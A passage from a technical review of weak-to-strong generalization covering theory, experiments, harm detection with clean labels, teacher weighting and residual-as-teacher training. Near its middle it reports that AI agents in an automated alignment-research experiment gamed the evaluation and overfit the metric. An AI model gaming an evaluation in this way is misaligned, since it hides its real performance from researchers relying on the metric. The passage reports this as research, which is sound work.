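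Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a version of this for ridge regression with many features, assuming that the target's weights are random and equally spread over all of them. The best penalty for the teacher is the noise variance times the number of features, divided by the number of clean labels. If the teacher's penalty is at or above this value, the student can never beat it. If the teacher's penalty is too small, the outcome depends on how many weak labels the student has:

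- With more weak labels than features, any sufficiently small positive penalty makes the student better than its teacher.
- With fewer, the student loses information about the teacher. It can win only if the teacher's penalty is far enough below the best value, and then only with a student penalty inside a certain range.

These results assume that each model applies the same penalty in every direction. Moniri and Hassani also show that a student can beat an optimally tuned teacher if the student's penalty varies between directions in a way that suits the target better. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) finds that, with suitable penalties, the student's error can fall at a faster rate than the teacher's as the models and datasets grow.

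### Training until the gain disappears

Stopping early limits how much the student copies the teacher, much as a penalty does, so training for longer can undo a gain. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studies this with a student that could classify everything correctly. The artificial images contain easy signals, hard signals or both, along with noise. The teacher is a linear network that has to guess when an image contains only hard signals. The student is a two-layer network that can learn both kinds of signal.

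Images with both signals make the early gain possible. The teacher labels them correctly because of the easy signal, and the student uses those labels to learn the hard signal. Oh and colleagues prove that, with enough weak labels, the student reaches a point early in training where it predicts the true label for every training image, including those the teacher mislabeled, and makes almost no errors on new images.

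In their simulations the teacher's accuracy was 85 percent. They trained students on three amounts of weak labels:

| Weak labels | Result |
|---|---|
| 75 | The student fits every weak label, but its test accuracy stays close to the teacher's |
| 2,000 | The student ends up more accurate than the teacher |
| 20,000 | Test accuracy becomes nearly perfect early on, then falls as training continues |

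The failure with 75 labels is overfitting, since 2,000 labels fix it. The decline with 20,000 labels happens despite ample data. Once the student fits the correctly labeled images, they contribute little to the gradient, and the mislabeled ones come to dominate it. The student then unlearns the hard signals to fit the teacher's mistakes. In experiments, Oh and colleagues observed this decline but did not prove that it must happen. In some of those experiments, the student finished below its teacher.

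A two-layer network of this kind can reproduce any linear one, so the theory predicts that the whole gain disappears in the limit. A final accuracy below the teacher's needs another explanation, such as finite data or incomplete training.

Oh and colleagues also tested pairs of handwritten digits, some dimmed to make them hard to see. After 300 passes over the data, the student was 1.4 points less accurate than its teacher with 500 weak labels, 2.4 points more accurate with 1,000, and 0.7 points more accurate with 2,500. This rise and fall fits their theory, but the student's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.2 to 4 points across the five runs at each size, so the later decline could be due to chance.

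## What do experiments show?

In most experiments, the student outperforms its teacher. The gain closely matches the misfit on artificial data, where the student's class contains or nearly contains the target, but on real data the misfit is usually larger than the gain. Some students perform worse than their teachers, but no published case isolates misspecification as the cause, and in several the training procedure is the more likely explanation.

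### Artificial data

Charikar and colleagues generated regression tasks with a random network that turns 8 inputs into 16 features. Each task's target was a weighted sum of those features. They gave the teacher a 2-layer network and the student an 8-layer one, pretrained both on 10 tasks, and then froze everything except the last layer. On each of 100 new tasks, the teacher's last layer learned from 2,000 clean labels and the student's from 2,000 weak ones. They then varied the design:

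| Variation | Assumption it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The student gets the target's own 16 features | None, since the class is convex and contains the target | Gain matches misfit |
| The student gets pretrained features, or slightly perturbed copies of the target's | Realizability | Gain matches misfit |
| A tanh, ReLU or sigmoid function follows the last layer | Convexity, and realizability to a small degree | Gain matches misfit |
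| Teacher and student swap networks | Realizability, with a teacher that represents the target better than the student does | Loss of accuracy matches misfit |

The second and fourth results fit the formula for linear classes. If ε is 1 percent of the misfit, for example, the gain can differ from the misfit by at most 20 percent.

The third result is encouraging but narrow. A non-convex class allows some teachers to be harmful, but the teachers tested here may not have been among them, or the class may have curved too little to matter. Charikar and colleagues did not measure the curvature, so the experiment doesn't show which explanation applies. They also used a single random seed for all their synthetic experiments.

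Mulgund and Pabbaraju repeated the design for classification, averaging 100 logistic heads and using the reverse KL loss that their theorem requires. Gain and misfit again agreed closely when there were 2, 10 or 50 possible answers, and less closely when there were 100. The theorem's error term grows with the number of answers, so the looser match was expected.

### Molecules: misspecification or too few labels?

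Charikar and colleagues also predicted properties of real molecules. The student was MolBERT, a 12-layer network pretrained on molecules, with a new linear last layer. The eight teachers were 2-layer versions of different widths with much less pretraining. The table shows, for each dataset, the teacher with the lowest value of Theorem 1's bound on the student's error, which is the teacher's error minus the misfit:

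| Dataset | Teacher's error minus misfit | Student's error | Misfit minus gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipop (solubility in fat) | 0.90 | 1.07 | 0.17 |
| FreeSolv (energy of dissolving in water) | −0.16 | 5.00 | 5.16 |
| ESOL (solubility in water) | −0.89 | 1.39 | 2.28 |

The inequality fails in all three rows and, averaged over three data splits, for every other teacher on every dataset. The students therefore gained less than their misfit, though they weren't necessarily worse than their teachers.

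Either misspecification or a shortage of labels can produce such a shortfall. Let v be the mean squared scatter of the student around the function it would learn from unlimited weak labels. Scatter adds v to the student's error, which lowers the gain, and also adds v to the misfit. For a linear last layer, if the scatter averages out, the expected shortfall is therefore

misfit − gain = 2⟨t − s, f − f*⟩ + 2v.

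The first term comes from misspecification. It is zero if the teacher captures none of the part of the truth that the student's class misses, and 2ε if the teacher captures all of that part exactly. On Lipop, either an ε of 0.087 with a teacher of the second kind or a v of 0.087 would explain the whole shortfall. On ESOL, the figure is 1.14. Both figures are below the student's total error, so either explanation is possible, and the negative numbers alone are not enough to choose between them.

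The shortfall varies erratically from teacher to teacher on both FreeSolv and ESOL, ranging from 0.09 to 6.5 on FreeSolv. The small size of the datasets helps explain this. FreeSolv has only about 640 molecules, so the weak labels can't determine the 768 weights in the student's last layer, and the scatter must be large. ESOL is not much better, with about 1,100 molecules.

Lipop, which has 4,200 molecules, shows a more regular pattern. The shortfall is about 0.04 for the two narrowest teachers and rises, with some exceptions, to 0.17 for the widest. Misspecification would produce this pattern, because a better teacher captures more of what the student's class misses. But labels from a wider teacher may also be harder to fit, which would increase the scatter. Training a student on the same number of clean labels, and then on more of them, would help separate these two explanations, but Charikar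 and colleagues do not report such an experiment.

Even where the inequality failed, the difference between the teacher's error and the misfit helped identify which teacher would produce the best student. On Lipop and ESOL, the teacher with the lowest difference produced the best student. On FreeSolv, that teacher's student had an error of 5.00, compared with 3.84 for the best student. The gain and misfit also followed the same trend when BERT-type language models scored school essays and French reviews.

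### Language and images: what happens when the reference changes

Mulgund and Pabbaraju tested their theorem on four language datasets, with GPT-2 as the teacher and its three larger versions as students, and on two image datasets, with the early image classifier AlexNet as the teacher. They trained only the heads. The models are old, but these tests are still the most direct check of the cross-entropy theory on real data. On the language datasets, every student had a lower test loss than its teacher, and on both kinds of data, larger misfits went with lower losses. But the misfit was consistently larger than the gain, while the theorem requires the gain to be at least as large as the misfit, up to the error term.

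Non-convexity could explain the discrepancy, since 100 heads only approximate a convex class. As the number of heads increased from 1 to 100, the discrepancy shrank on every dataset except ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes make the error term large. After a certain point, adding more heads made little difference.

The remaining possible explanation for the discrepancy is a lack of realizability. Even students trained on clean labels had a substantial test loss, so Mulgund and Pabbaraju replaced the truth with the predictions of the best such student, which belong to the student's class by construction. When they measured both models' errors against those predictions, gain and misfit agreed much better. This is good evidence that the lack of realizability caused much of the discrepancy.

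Measuring gain against the best student in the class reveals little about real gain, because anything the teacher gets right that the class cannot represent counts as error. Suppose the teacher of the straight-line student is perfect and answers x². The student learns the best line, x − 1/6, which has error ε, so its real gain is −ε. If that line becomes the reference, the student's error is zero and the teacher's is ε. The gain is now +ε, which equals the misfit, although neither model has changed. For a linear class under squared loss, gain measured this way always equals the misfit, whatever the truth is.

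The clean-label student's test loss also reflects more than ε. It includes uncertainty in the labels themselves, and the effects of a limited sample, a penalty on large weights and an objective that, as Mulgund and Pabbaraju note, is hard to minimize. The "best" student found by this training may therefore not be the best possible one.

### Bias and variance in fine-tuned language models

Xu and colleagues trained all layers of GPT-2 and Qwen models, using several training samples and random seeds. They split the test loss into variance (the spread of the trained models' predictions around their average) and bias (the divergence of that average from the true labels). On Amazon reviews, the students' bias was much larger than their variance. Using larger students mainly reduced bias, and averaging several teachers' predictions mainly reduced variance.

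Misspecified students would have high bias, but high bias has other possible causes. A mistake that all the teachers share also counts as bias if the students copy it, and so does anything that brief training consistently fails to learn. The calculation also uses hard true labels, with probabilities of 0 or 1. If the real probability of "yes" for some input is 0.9, a student that always predicts exactly 0.9 has a bias of 0.33 and no variance, although it could not do better.

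Their results on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences between chatbot replies, show how a larger student can do worse than a smaller one. The teacher in this table is Qwen-1.8B, and the figures are test accuracies in percent:

| Student | Cross-entropy | Reverse cross-entropy | Mixture of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 68.45 | 69.08 | 69.20 |
| Qwen-14B | 66.03 | 67.45 | 69.20 |

When trained with plain cross-entropy, the larger student scores 2.4 points lower than the smaller one. With 4,000 test examples, each score has a sampling error of about 0.7 points, so the gap is probably not just chance. Xu and colleagues do not list the teacher's accuracy next to these numbers, so the numbers don't show whether either student did worse than the teacher.

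In the mixture (last column), the student uses reverse cross-entropy on the examples where the teacher is least sure and ordinary cross-entropy on the rest. The same 14B network, with the same teacher, reaches 69.20 percent this way, so its class contains a function at least that accurate. This suggests that the 66.03 percent reflects the loss and the way training handled uncertain labels. The mixture's advantage is probably somewhat inflated, because they tuned one of its settings and reported the best result. Noise in the preferences may also contribute. Mulgund and Pabbaraju left HH-RLHF out of their tests because, in an earlier public replication, no model seemed to do better than guessing on it.

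### Students below their teachers

The clearest reports come from Jeon and colleagues, whose teachers label unfamiliar data. Besides the 11 kinds of image corruption on which students lost to their teachers, they describe several other cases. Accuracies are in percent, and the last column is for the same strong model trained on clean labels:

| Case | Teacher | Student | Clean-label student |
|---|---|---|---|
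| Satellite images from a new period, one teacher | 26.18 | 25.68 | 59.72 |
| Average of three image datasets, teachers trained on different subsets | 47.40 | 46.34 | 84.63 |
| Ordinary photographs, Bayesian combination of three teachers | 54.90 | 49.98 | 74.49 |
| Amazon reviews, Bayesian combination of three teachers | 66.34 | 59.07 | 75.66 |

In the satellite case, the student is a linear classifier on the frozen features of a vision transformer. Training it on clean labels more than doubles its accuracy, so most of its error comes from the weak labels rather than from limits on what it can represent. As *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) also points out, a student that imitates its teacher perfectly has exactly the teacher's error.

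Copying explains why the student does not improve, but it can't explain the further loss of half a point. Misspecification might explain it, because the student trained on clean labels gets 40 percent of the images wrong, and a small approximation error can outweigh the little teacher error that the student filters out. But the loss could also come from limited labels, from training on cross-entropy while the table reports accuracy, or from chance, since half a point is a small difference. The same explanations could account for the drop of about one point in the second row.

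In the last two rows, most of the failure must come from the Bayesian training method, which Jeon and colleagues had to implement themselves. After ordinary training on one teacher's labels, the same strong models scored 66.83 percent on photographs and 70.97 percent on reviews, well above the teachers. The models could therefore represent better answers and learn them from weak labels.

The review student in that last row is Qwen2.5-14B. With ordinary training, the language models in these tests scored higher than their teachers in all ten comparisons, which included Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and two medical models. Some margins were tiny. On unfamiliar reviews, an 8-billion-parameter Llama student scored 68.60 percent and its 1-billion-parameter teacher scored 68.17 percent.

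Some reports of harm compare the student with the same model trained on clean data, rather than with its teacher. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) pretrained language models with the Llama 3 architecture on a mixture of real text and a teacher's predictions. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A student with 1.7 billion parameters reached 12.2 when trained on real text alone. Adding the predictions of a 0.7-billion-parameter teacher that had seen little text raised the student's perplexity by 2.9 percent, to about 12.6, which was still far better than the teacher's 21.2. The student also trained on real text, so this setup differs further from one in which the student sees only weak labels.

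Adding more weak labels can also reduce the student's gain. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a large study by Busbridge and colleagues on distillation in language models, in which adding teacher-labeled examples eventually drove the gain towards zero, even when the student was much more capable than the teacher. This result is more consistent with the student copying its teacher than with misspecification, which could leave the student worse than its teacher no matter how many labels there are.

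A student can also fail on particular inputs even when its average performance looks good. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) studies this in four training pipelines on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences. It focuses on cases where the student is confidently wrong in its teacher's blind spots. The student may inherit these errors from the teacher or make them where the teacher was only unsure, and a well-specified student could make either kind.

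### When training keeps the student from the target

A large network with all its layers trained can probably represent very good approximations to most targets, but training may never reach them. The weak labels pull the network towards the teacher, and training passes through only the functions along one path from the pretrained starting point.

Suppose the target is z and the teacher answers 0.5u + z, where u and z are independent random signs. The teacher's squared error is then 0.25. The student can learn any weights on u and z. Both weights start at zero, but the student learns the weight on u a hundred times faster. After time τ, it has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−τ) of the teacher's weight on u and 1 − e^(−0.01τ) of the teacher's weight on z.

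The student learns the teacher's mistake first. Its error falls from 1.15 at τ = 5 to 0.39 at τ = 100 and continues toward 0.25. The student is worse than its teacher at every stopping time, although its class is convex and contains the target. Someone who saw only the error after a fixed amount of training could mistake this for misspecification. One difference is that longer training reduces the harm here but cannot reduce approximation error.

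Lu and Liu's experiments contain an example of the ambiguity. When an 8-billion-parameter teacher trained on 300 billion tokens (pieces of text) supervised the 1.7-billion-parameter student, the student's best perplexity was about 11.7, against the teacher's 6.8. That student trained on 50 billion tokens, and the same architecture reached 10.2 after ordinary training on 300 billion. So at least a quarter of the difference in cross-entropy comes from limited training rather than the size of the network. It is unknown how much of the rest a longer run would remove.

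Training can also damage what the student has already learned. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) analyzes a two-layer network that learns a reward made up of several tasks. Each task depends on one direction in the input, which pretraining has already narrowed to a small subspace. The teacher has learned only one of the tasks. Under weak-to-strong training, with inputs drawn mostly from that task's subspace, many of the student's neurons align with the correct direction while its features for other tasks remain intact.

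The alignment is guaranteed only up to an error set by the largest of three quantities: the teacher's approximation error, the misalignment of the teacher's neurons, and the share of training inputs that come from other tasks. The student could represent the exact direction, so this error comes from the supervision. Awano and Suzuki also show that standard fine-tuning, which uses inputs spread over all directions and the task's true reward as the label, overwrites features for other tasks whose directions resemble the one being learned. Training then moves the network away from part of the overall target, even though the labels are clean and the network starts with the features it needs.

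*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* recommends brief training to limit copying, but this can also keep a student from reaching the target. Xu and colleagues used early stopping and only one or two passes over the data, so their students may have missed parts of the truth that take longer to learn.

A recent experiment shows how much the procedure can matter. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* used Qwen 3-4B-Base as the student and the much smaller Qwen 1.5-0.5B-Chat as the teacher. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four of the most promising known methods and closed 23 percent of the gap between the teacher and a student trained on clean labels. A team of AI agents then closed 97 percent of the gap with the same two models. The team consisted of nine instances of Claude Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on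 an alignment task*. Limits of the student's model class therefore don't explain most of the gap that the researchers left.

There are reasons to be cautious about the 97 percent figure. Anthropic's technical report describes agents gaming the evaluation in ways the researchers had not anticipated and warns about overfitting to the metric. According to The Decoder's headline, the results vanished in production. The measure also uses the clean-label student as the ceiling, so a student could close the whole gap and still have whatever approximation error the clean-label student has.

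## How can harm be detected and reduced?

There is no general way to tell whether a student is better or worse than its teacher without clean labels, but the comparison is easy with them, and a few hundred can be enough. Reducing harm is harder, because most remedies correct the teacher's mistakes and leave the approximation error ε unchanged.

### Why unlabeled data cannot settle the question

In the earlier example with two targets, the same student gains 3 over its teacher on one target and loses 1 on the other. Suppose a procedure uses only the two models and any amount of unlabeled data, and reports a gain with probability q. These inputs are the same for both targets, so q is too. The procedure is wrong with probability q if the student is worse and 1 − q if it is better. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one is 1/2 or more, which is Li and Cai's impossibility result.

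Knowing the teacher's error and ε would not help either. In another of their examples, u, v and z are independent random signs, and the target is either u + v + 2z or u + v − 2z. The teacher can use only u and has learned the best function it can, which is u. The student can learn only multiples of u − v + 2z. For both targets, the teacher's error is 5 and ε is 10/3, so a student trained on clean labels would beat the teacher. But when the student is trained on weak labels, its error is 1/6 lower than the teacher's if the target is u + v + 2z and 2.5 higher if the target is u + v − 2z.

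### One unknown average

Although unlabeled data cannot settle the question, they leave only one number unknown. Expanding the two squared errors gives

gain = ‖t − f‖² − ‖s − f‖² = ‖t‖² − ‖s‖² − 2⟨f, t − s⟩.

The term ‖f‖² appears in both errors, so it cancels when we subtract one from the other. Unlabeled inputs are enough to measure ‖t‖² and ‖s‖². The unknown is ⟨f, t − s⟩, the average product of the target and the difference between the teacher's and student's predictions. In the example with two targets, t − s is v, and this average is 1 for one target and −1 for the other. The formula holds for any two models, regardless of the student's class or training method.

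Knowing how the teacher learned is occasionally enough to calculate the missing average, ⟨f, t − s⟩. If the teacher is the exact least-squares fit to the target in some linear class, its error is orthogonal to every function in that class. If the student's function is also in the class, then so is t − s, and therefore ⟨f, t − s⟩ = ⟨t, t − s⟩. Substituting this into the formula gives a gain of −M, so the student is worse than the teacher by exactly the misfit. For example, a teacher that can fit any quadratic learns x² exactly, and its straight-line student's error is higher by ε.

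Li and Cai prove that when the teacher's training equations are known exactly, unlabeled data determine every gain if and only if no student's function has a component in a direction that those equations leave unconstrained. In the example with u, v and z, the student's function contains v and z, which the teacher's training ignored. Real teachers rarely follow such equations exactly, so the missing average usually has to come from clean labels.

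### Testing with clean labels

The direct test takes n inputs with clean labels that played no part in training. For each one, it computes the teacher's squared error minus the student's, and then it averages these differences. If y is the label, each difference is

(t − y)² − (s − y)² = t² − s² − 2y(t − s).

The y² terms cancel. If y is the target plus noise that averages zero at every input, the noise doesn't change the expected difference, which equals the gain. If the noise also has constant variance σ², it adds 4σ²M to the variance of the differences.

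If the per-example differences have a standard deviation of 0.3, the average of n differences has a standard error of 0.3/√n, and a 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side. For a measured gain of 0.03, the interval excludes zero once n reaches about (1.96 × 0.3/0.03)², or 384 labels. If the true gain is 0.03, the measured gain will be smaller than that about half the time, so 384 labels detect the gain only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80 percent takes about 785 labels. Detecting a gain one third as large takes nine times as many labels, and Li and Cai prove that in the worst case no test can improve on this inverse-square scaling.

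The straight-line student with the teacher x² + 0.05 is an easier case. Suppose the labels have noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the noise variance, 0.01, is larger than either model's error. Measuring against these labels raises the average error from 0.0025 to 0.0125 for the teacher and from 0.0081 to 0.0181 for the student. The teacher's error minus the student's is still −0.0056, and about 32 labels are enough for the interval to exclude zero.

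The test also works for classifiers. Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so random noise cancels in the same way. With accuracy, however, if each yes-or-no label has a 10 percent chance of being flipped, the measured difference shrinks by a fifth but keeps its sign.

If the people who write the clean labels make the same mistakes as the teacher, the test favors the teacher, and more labels do not correct this because systematic errors do not cancel. The labeled inputs also need to come from the inputs on which people will use the student. An average can still miss harm to small groups. A group that makes up 0.1 percent of inputs has about a 68 percent chance of being absent from a random sample of 384 labeled inputs.

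Testing many teacher-student pairs on the same labels creates a multiple-comparisons problem. With 32 independent pairs whose true gains are all zero, at least one 95 percent interval would exclude zero about 81 percent of the time. Li and Cai give wider intervals that hold for all pairs at once and for every weighted average of the teachers, including one chosen with the same labels. In their simulations, the number of labels needed to get every sign right 90 percent of the time depended on how similar the comparisons were. When all the students failed to absorb the same function, about 100 to 110 labels were enough for anywhere from 2 to 256 teachers. When these functions were independent, the number rose from 175 labels with 2 teachers to 749 with 256.

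If the test finds harm, the simplest response is to use the teacher's answers directly, but mixing the two models can work even better. The mixture s + a(t − s) has its lowest error at a = ⟨f − s, t − s⟩/M, which can be estimated from the same clean labels. With the teacher x³ and its straight-line student, the best a is about 0.65. The mixture's error is then 0.0079, compared with 0.0095 for the teacher and 0.0133 for the student. The mixture can have a lower error than every straight line that fits the weak labels because it restores some of the curvature that the student dropped.

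### Tests that rely on a limit

For a convex class and exact training, a misfit above 4ε guarantees a gain. Using this condition requires an estimate of ε. The obvious estimate, the test error of a student trained on clean labels, is usually too high because it also includes error from the limited sample and the noise variance. The noise variance would cancel in a difference between two models' errors, but this estimate uses only one model.

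With the noise from the last example, the straight-line student's ε of 0.0056 would appear to be at least 0.0156, and the threshold would rise from 0.022 to 0.062. A student trained on the teacher x² + 2r has a misfit of 0.05, so it passes with the true ε but fails with the estimate, even though it gains 0.017. Two independent labels for each input would help correct the estimate, since half their average squared difference estimates the noise variance.

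Overestimating ε makes the condition harder to meet, so it cannot produce a false guarantee. But a misfit below 4ε is inconclusive. The direct test doesn't assume convexity or exact training and doesn't require training another student, so it is usually the better use of clean labels.

Li and Cai also give bounds for someone who has no clean labels but does have a rough reference function f₀. For a linear class, let ρ be a limit on the length of the part of f − f₀ that the student cannot represent. The gain then lies between

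M − 2⟨f₀, t − s⟩ − 2ρ√M and M − 2⟨f₀, t − s⟩ + 2ρ√M,

and no narrower interval is possible without further information. With f₀ = 0 and ρ = √ε, this is the earlier interval around the misfit.

A good reference can narrow the interval enough to guarantee a gain. The teacher x² − 3r has a misfit of 4ε, so without a reference the gain could be anything from 0 to 8ε. Suppose the reference is an older model with half of the target's curvature, f₀ = x − 1/6 + ½r, so that ρ is ½√ε. The interval becomes 4ε to 8ε, and the true gain is 8ε. However, the limit ρ has to come from outside knowledge. If the reference is an average of several models, their disagreements do not reveal an error that they all share.

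### A richer student class

Adding features to the student lowers ε, but it can also make the student reproduce more of the teacher's error. Suppose a linear class gains one feature that is orthogonal to the existing ones. If the target's component along this feature has mean square a² and the teacher's error has a component with mean square b², then ε falls by a² and the transmitted error rises by b², so the student improves only if a² exceeds b².

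For the straight-line student, the natural extra feature is r, which allows it to fit any quadratic:

| Teacher | Error of the straight-line student | Error of the quadratic student |
|---|---|---|
| x² + 0.05 | 0.0081 | 0.0025 |
| x² − 3r | 0.0056 | 0.05 |

With the larger, quadratic class, the student matches its teacher unless training stops early. This removes the harm from the teacher x² + 0.05, but it also removes the gain from the teacher x² − 3r, because the student can now copy that teacher's wrong curvature.

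If the harm comes from a non-convex class, adding features may not help, and averaging several heads addresses the problem more directly.

### Choosing and combining teachers

Only the transmitted part of a teacher's error affects a linear student, so the most accurate teacher is not always the best one. The teacher x² + 0.05 has a twentieth of the error of the teacher x² − 3r, but its linear student has the larger error.

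A larger gain also doesn't necessarily mean a better student. Suppose one teacher's error consists of 4 transmitted and 5 filtered out, and another's consists of 0.1 transmitted and 1 filtered out. The first teacher's student has a gain of 5 − ε and an error of 4 + ε, while the second's has a gain of 1 − ε and an error of 0.1 + ε. The better comparison is between the students' own errors, which the direct test can make if the second student replaces the teacher in the formula.

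Unlabeled data can be enough to measure a student's gain over its teacher without being enough to show which of two students is better. Suppose an engineer knows that the target is in the student's class, so that the gain equals the misfit. Two teachers answer 2u + z + v and −2u + z − v, and the student can use only u and z. Both students gain exactly 1. Their errors are 3.25 and 7.25 if the target is ½u, and 7.25 and 3.25 if it is −½u, but the unlabeled data are the same in both cases.

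In Li and Cai's simulations, the rank correlation between a teacher's accuracy and the quality of its student was 0.70 when the teachers' errors spread evenly in all directions and 0.34 when the errors had more structure. Li and Cai leave open which case is closer to practice.

Training a linear student on a weighted average of teachers gives the same weighted average of the students trained on each teacher separately. Averaging therefore helps only if it cancels errors that the student would learn from the teachers. If two teachers have the mistakes u + v and u − v, an equal mixture reduces the teacher's error from 2 to 1. But a student that can represent u and not v still learns u. No choice of weights can bring a linear student's error below ε.

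A small number of clean labels can be enough to set the teachers' weights. Li and Cai show that if the labels have a mean square of at most 1 at every input, the expected error from imperfect weights is at most k/n, where n is the number of clean labels and k is at most the number of teachers minus one. With five teachers and 400 labels, the bound is at most 0.01. It does not depend on how many features the student has, so weighting the teachers takes far fewer clean labels than training the student on them directly.

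The advantage disappears when clean labels are plentiful. In their analysis with normally distributed features and a target in the student's class, suppose there are five teachers, the noise variance is 1, the target varies strongly along 50 features, and the best weighted average of the students has an error of 0.05. With 100 clean labels to set the weights, the expected error is about 0.094, while any method that uses those labels alone has an error of at least about 0.5. With 1,000 labels, the weighted students reach 0.054, and ordinary least squares on the clean labels alone reaches 0.053.

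### Clean labels in the training data

Clean labels can also replace some of the weak labels in training. If a random share p of the labels is clean, the labels at each input average f + (1 − p)(t − f). A linear student then has the error

ε + (1 − p)² × transmitted error.

Replacing 10 percent of the labels with clean ones removes 19 percent of the transmitted error, and replacing half removes 75 percent. Replacing only 200 labels out of 10,000 removes 4 percent. An engineer could give those 200 more weight, but a student with many features would then fit their noise. Neither replacing labels nor reweighting them changes ε.

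Correct labels from a different task are less reliable. In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) treat a language model as a mixture of hidden concepts whose proportions differ between an old task and a new one. They prove that a student trained jointly on correct labels from the old task and weak labels for the new one keeps an error that more data cannot remove, because both sets are biased for the new task. Such an error also remains if the strong model rewrites the weak labels before training. They construct an idealized procedure that converges to the truth, but say it may be impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

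Labeled data from a related task can instead help decide which weak labels to keep. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also tested the filter from their chess experiments on general-knowledge questions. The filter uses the teacher's internal activations. They trained it on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and applied it to five other multiple-choice datasets. The table gives average accuracies in percent. The teachers were OLMo2-1B (43.1%) and Qwen3-0.6B (52.6%).

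| Student | Before training | Unfiltered weak labels | Labels on which two teachers agree | Filtered weak labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 65.1 | 69.3 | 70.9 | 73.7 | 73.8 |
| OLMo2-13B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 76.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 85.1 | 87.1 | 87.0 |

About 98 percent of the labels the filter kept were correct, but on olympiad-style mathematics problems only 69 percent were. The filter also worked less well when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

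Filtering changes which inputs the student trains on, so it can harm a misspecified student even if every remaining label is correct. Suppose the straight-line student has to predict x² between 0 and 1, but the filter keeps only inputs below 0.5. The student learns x/2 − 1/24. Its mean squared error over the whole interval is 0.042, more than seven times that of the best line.

### Residual-as-teacher training

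Yamamoto and Wainwright propose changing what the teacher predicts. In their method, residual-as-teacher, the teacher estimates the student's errors instead of the answers themselves. It requires labeled source data, unlabeled inputs from the setting where people will use the student (the target inputs), and a teacher that one can retrain. For squared error, each round has four steps:

1. Run the current student on the source inputs and subtract the correct labels from its answers. These differences are the residuals.
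2. Train the teacher to predict the residuals from the inputs.
3. Use the teacher to estimate the student's errors on the target inputs.
4. Subtract a fraction of each estimated error from the student's answer there, and fit the student to the corrected answers.

The rounds repeat until the student stops changing. The procedure resembles boosting, except that boosting adds a component to the model each round, while here the student stays in its original class.

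To see why this corrects teacher bias, suppose the penalty on the teacher is so strong that it halves the values of any function the teacher learns. The target function is x², the labeled inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the target inputs lie between 1 and 2. The student can fit only straight lines.

| Training method | Student | Error between 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Directly on the source labels | x − 1/6 | 1.34 |
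| Imitating the teacher | 1.5x − 13/12 | 1.55 |
| Residual-as-teacher | 3x − 13/6 | 0.0056 |

The imitating student learns the best line for x²/2. Residual-as-teacher training with full corrections, starting from a student that outputs zero, produces the same line after one round. In the next round, the teacher learns half of the remaining error, so the student moves halfway from its current line to the best one. After five rounds, it has covered 97 percent of the distance from zero to the best line. The student converges to the best line because the teacher's estimate, though always half the true error, has the right sign. The direct student fails because its line is the best one for the wrong inputs.

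Yamamoto and Wainwright prove that the final student's distance from the best (penalized) member of its class depends on how well the teacher estimates the student's remaining errors. With imitation, the distance depends instead on the teacher's bias in learning the entire target. Misspecification weakens the advantage of estimating only the errors, because some errors always remain for the teacher to estimate. For example, if the student fits a straight line to a curved target and the teacher's estimate of the leftover curvature is tilted, the student's line will tilt too.

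On the kernel ridge regression problems where imitating the teacher fails even with more data, residual-as-teacher training with n source labels has an error of order n^(−2β/(2α+1)), the best rate possible with the same data. Here α and β describe how quickly the importance of successive features falls off in the source and target inputs, respectively. When both are 1, a thousand times as many labels reduce the error about a hundredfold. The theorem shows that the method can remove teacher bias, but it assumes that the student's function space contains the target, so it does not cover a misspecified student.

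They also tested residual-as-teacher training on ImageNette, a set of about 13,000 photographs from ten easily distinguished classes. The teachers were small neural networks trained on features of ordinary photographs, and the student was a linear classifier on the same features. The target images were pixelated or distorted with an elastic blur at five levels of severity. At low levels, the student trained to imitate the teacher had slightly lower cross-entropy. At higher levels of pixelation, residual-as-teacher training did better with both reported teachers. With elastic blur, its advantage was much larger for the teacher with 4 units in its first layer than for the one with 16. These results average 100 random splits of the data, but they are weak evidence about large language models because the student was a small linear classifier.

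The method needs labeled source data, which limits where it applies. An engineer might have correct answers to easy questions and want to train a student on hard ones. The method then assumes that inputs and answers are related in the same way for both, and that what the teacher learns about the student's errors on easy questions carries over to hard ones. In the straight-line example, the student still has an error of 0.0056 even though both assumptions hold, because every round ends by fitting another straight line.
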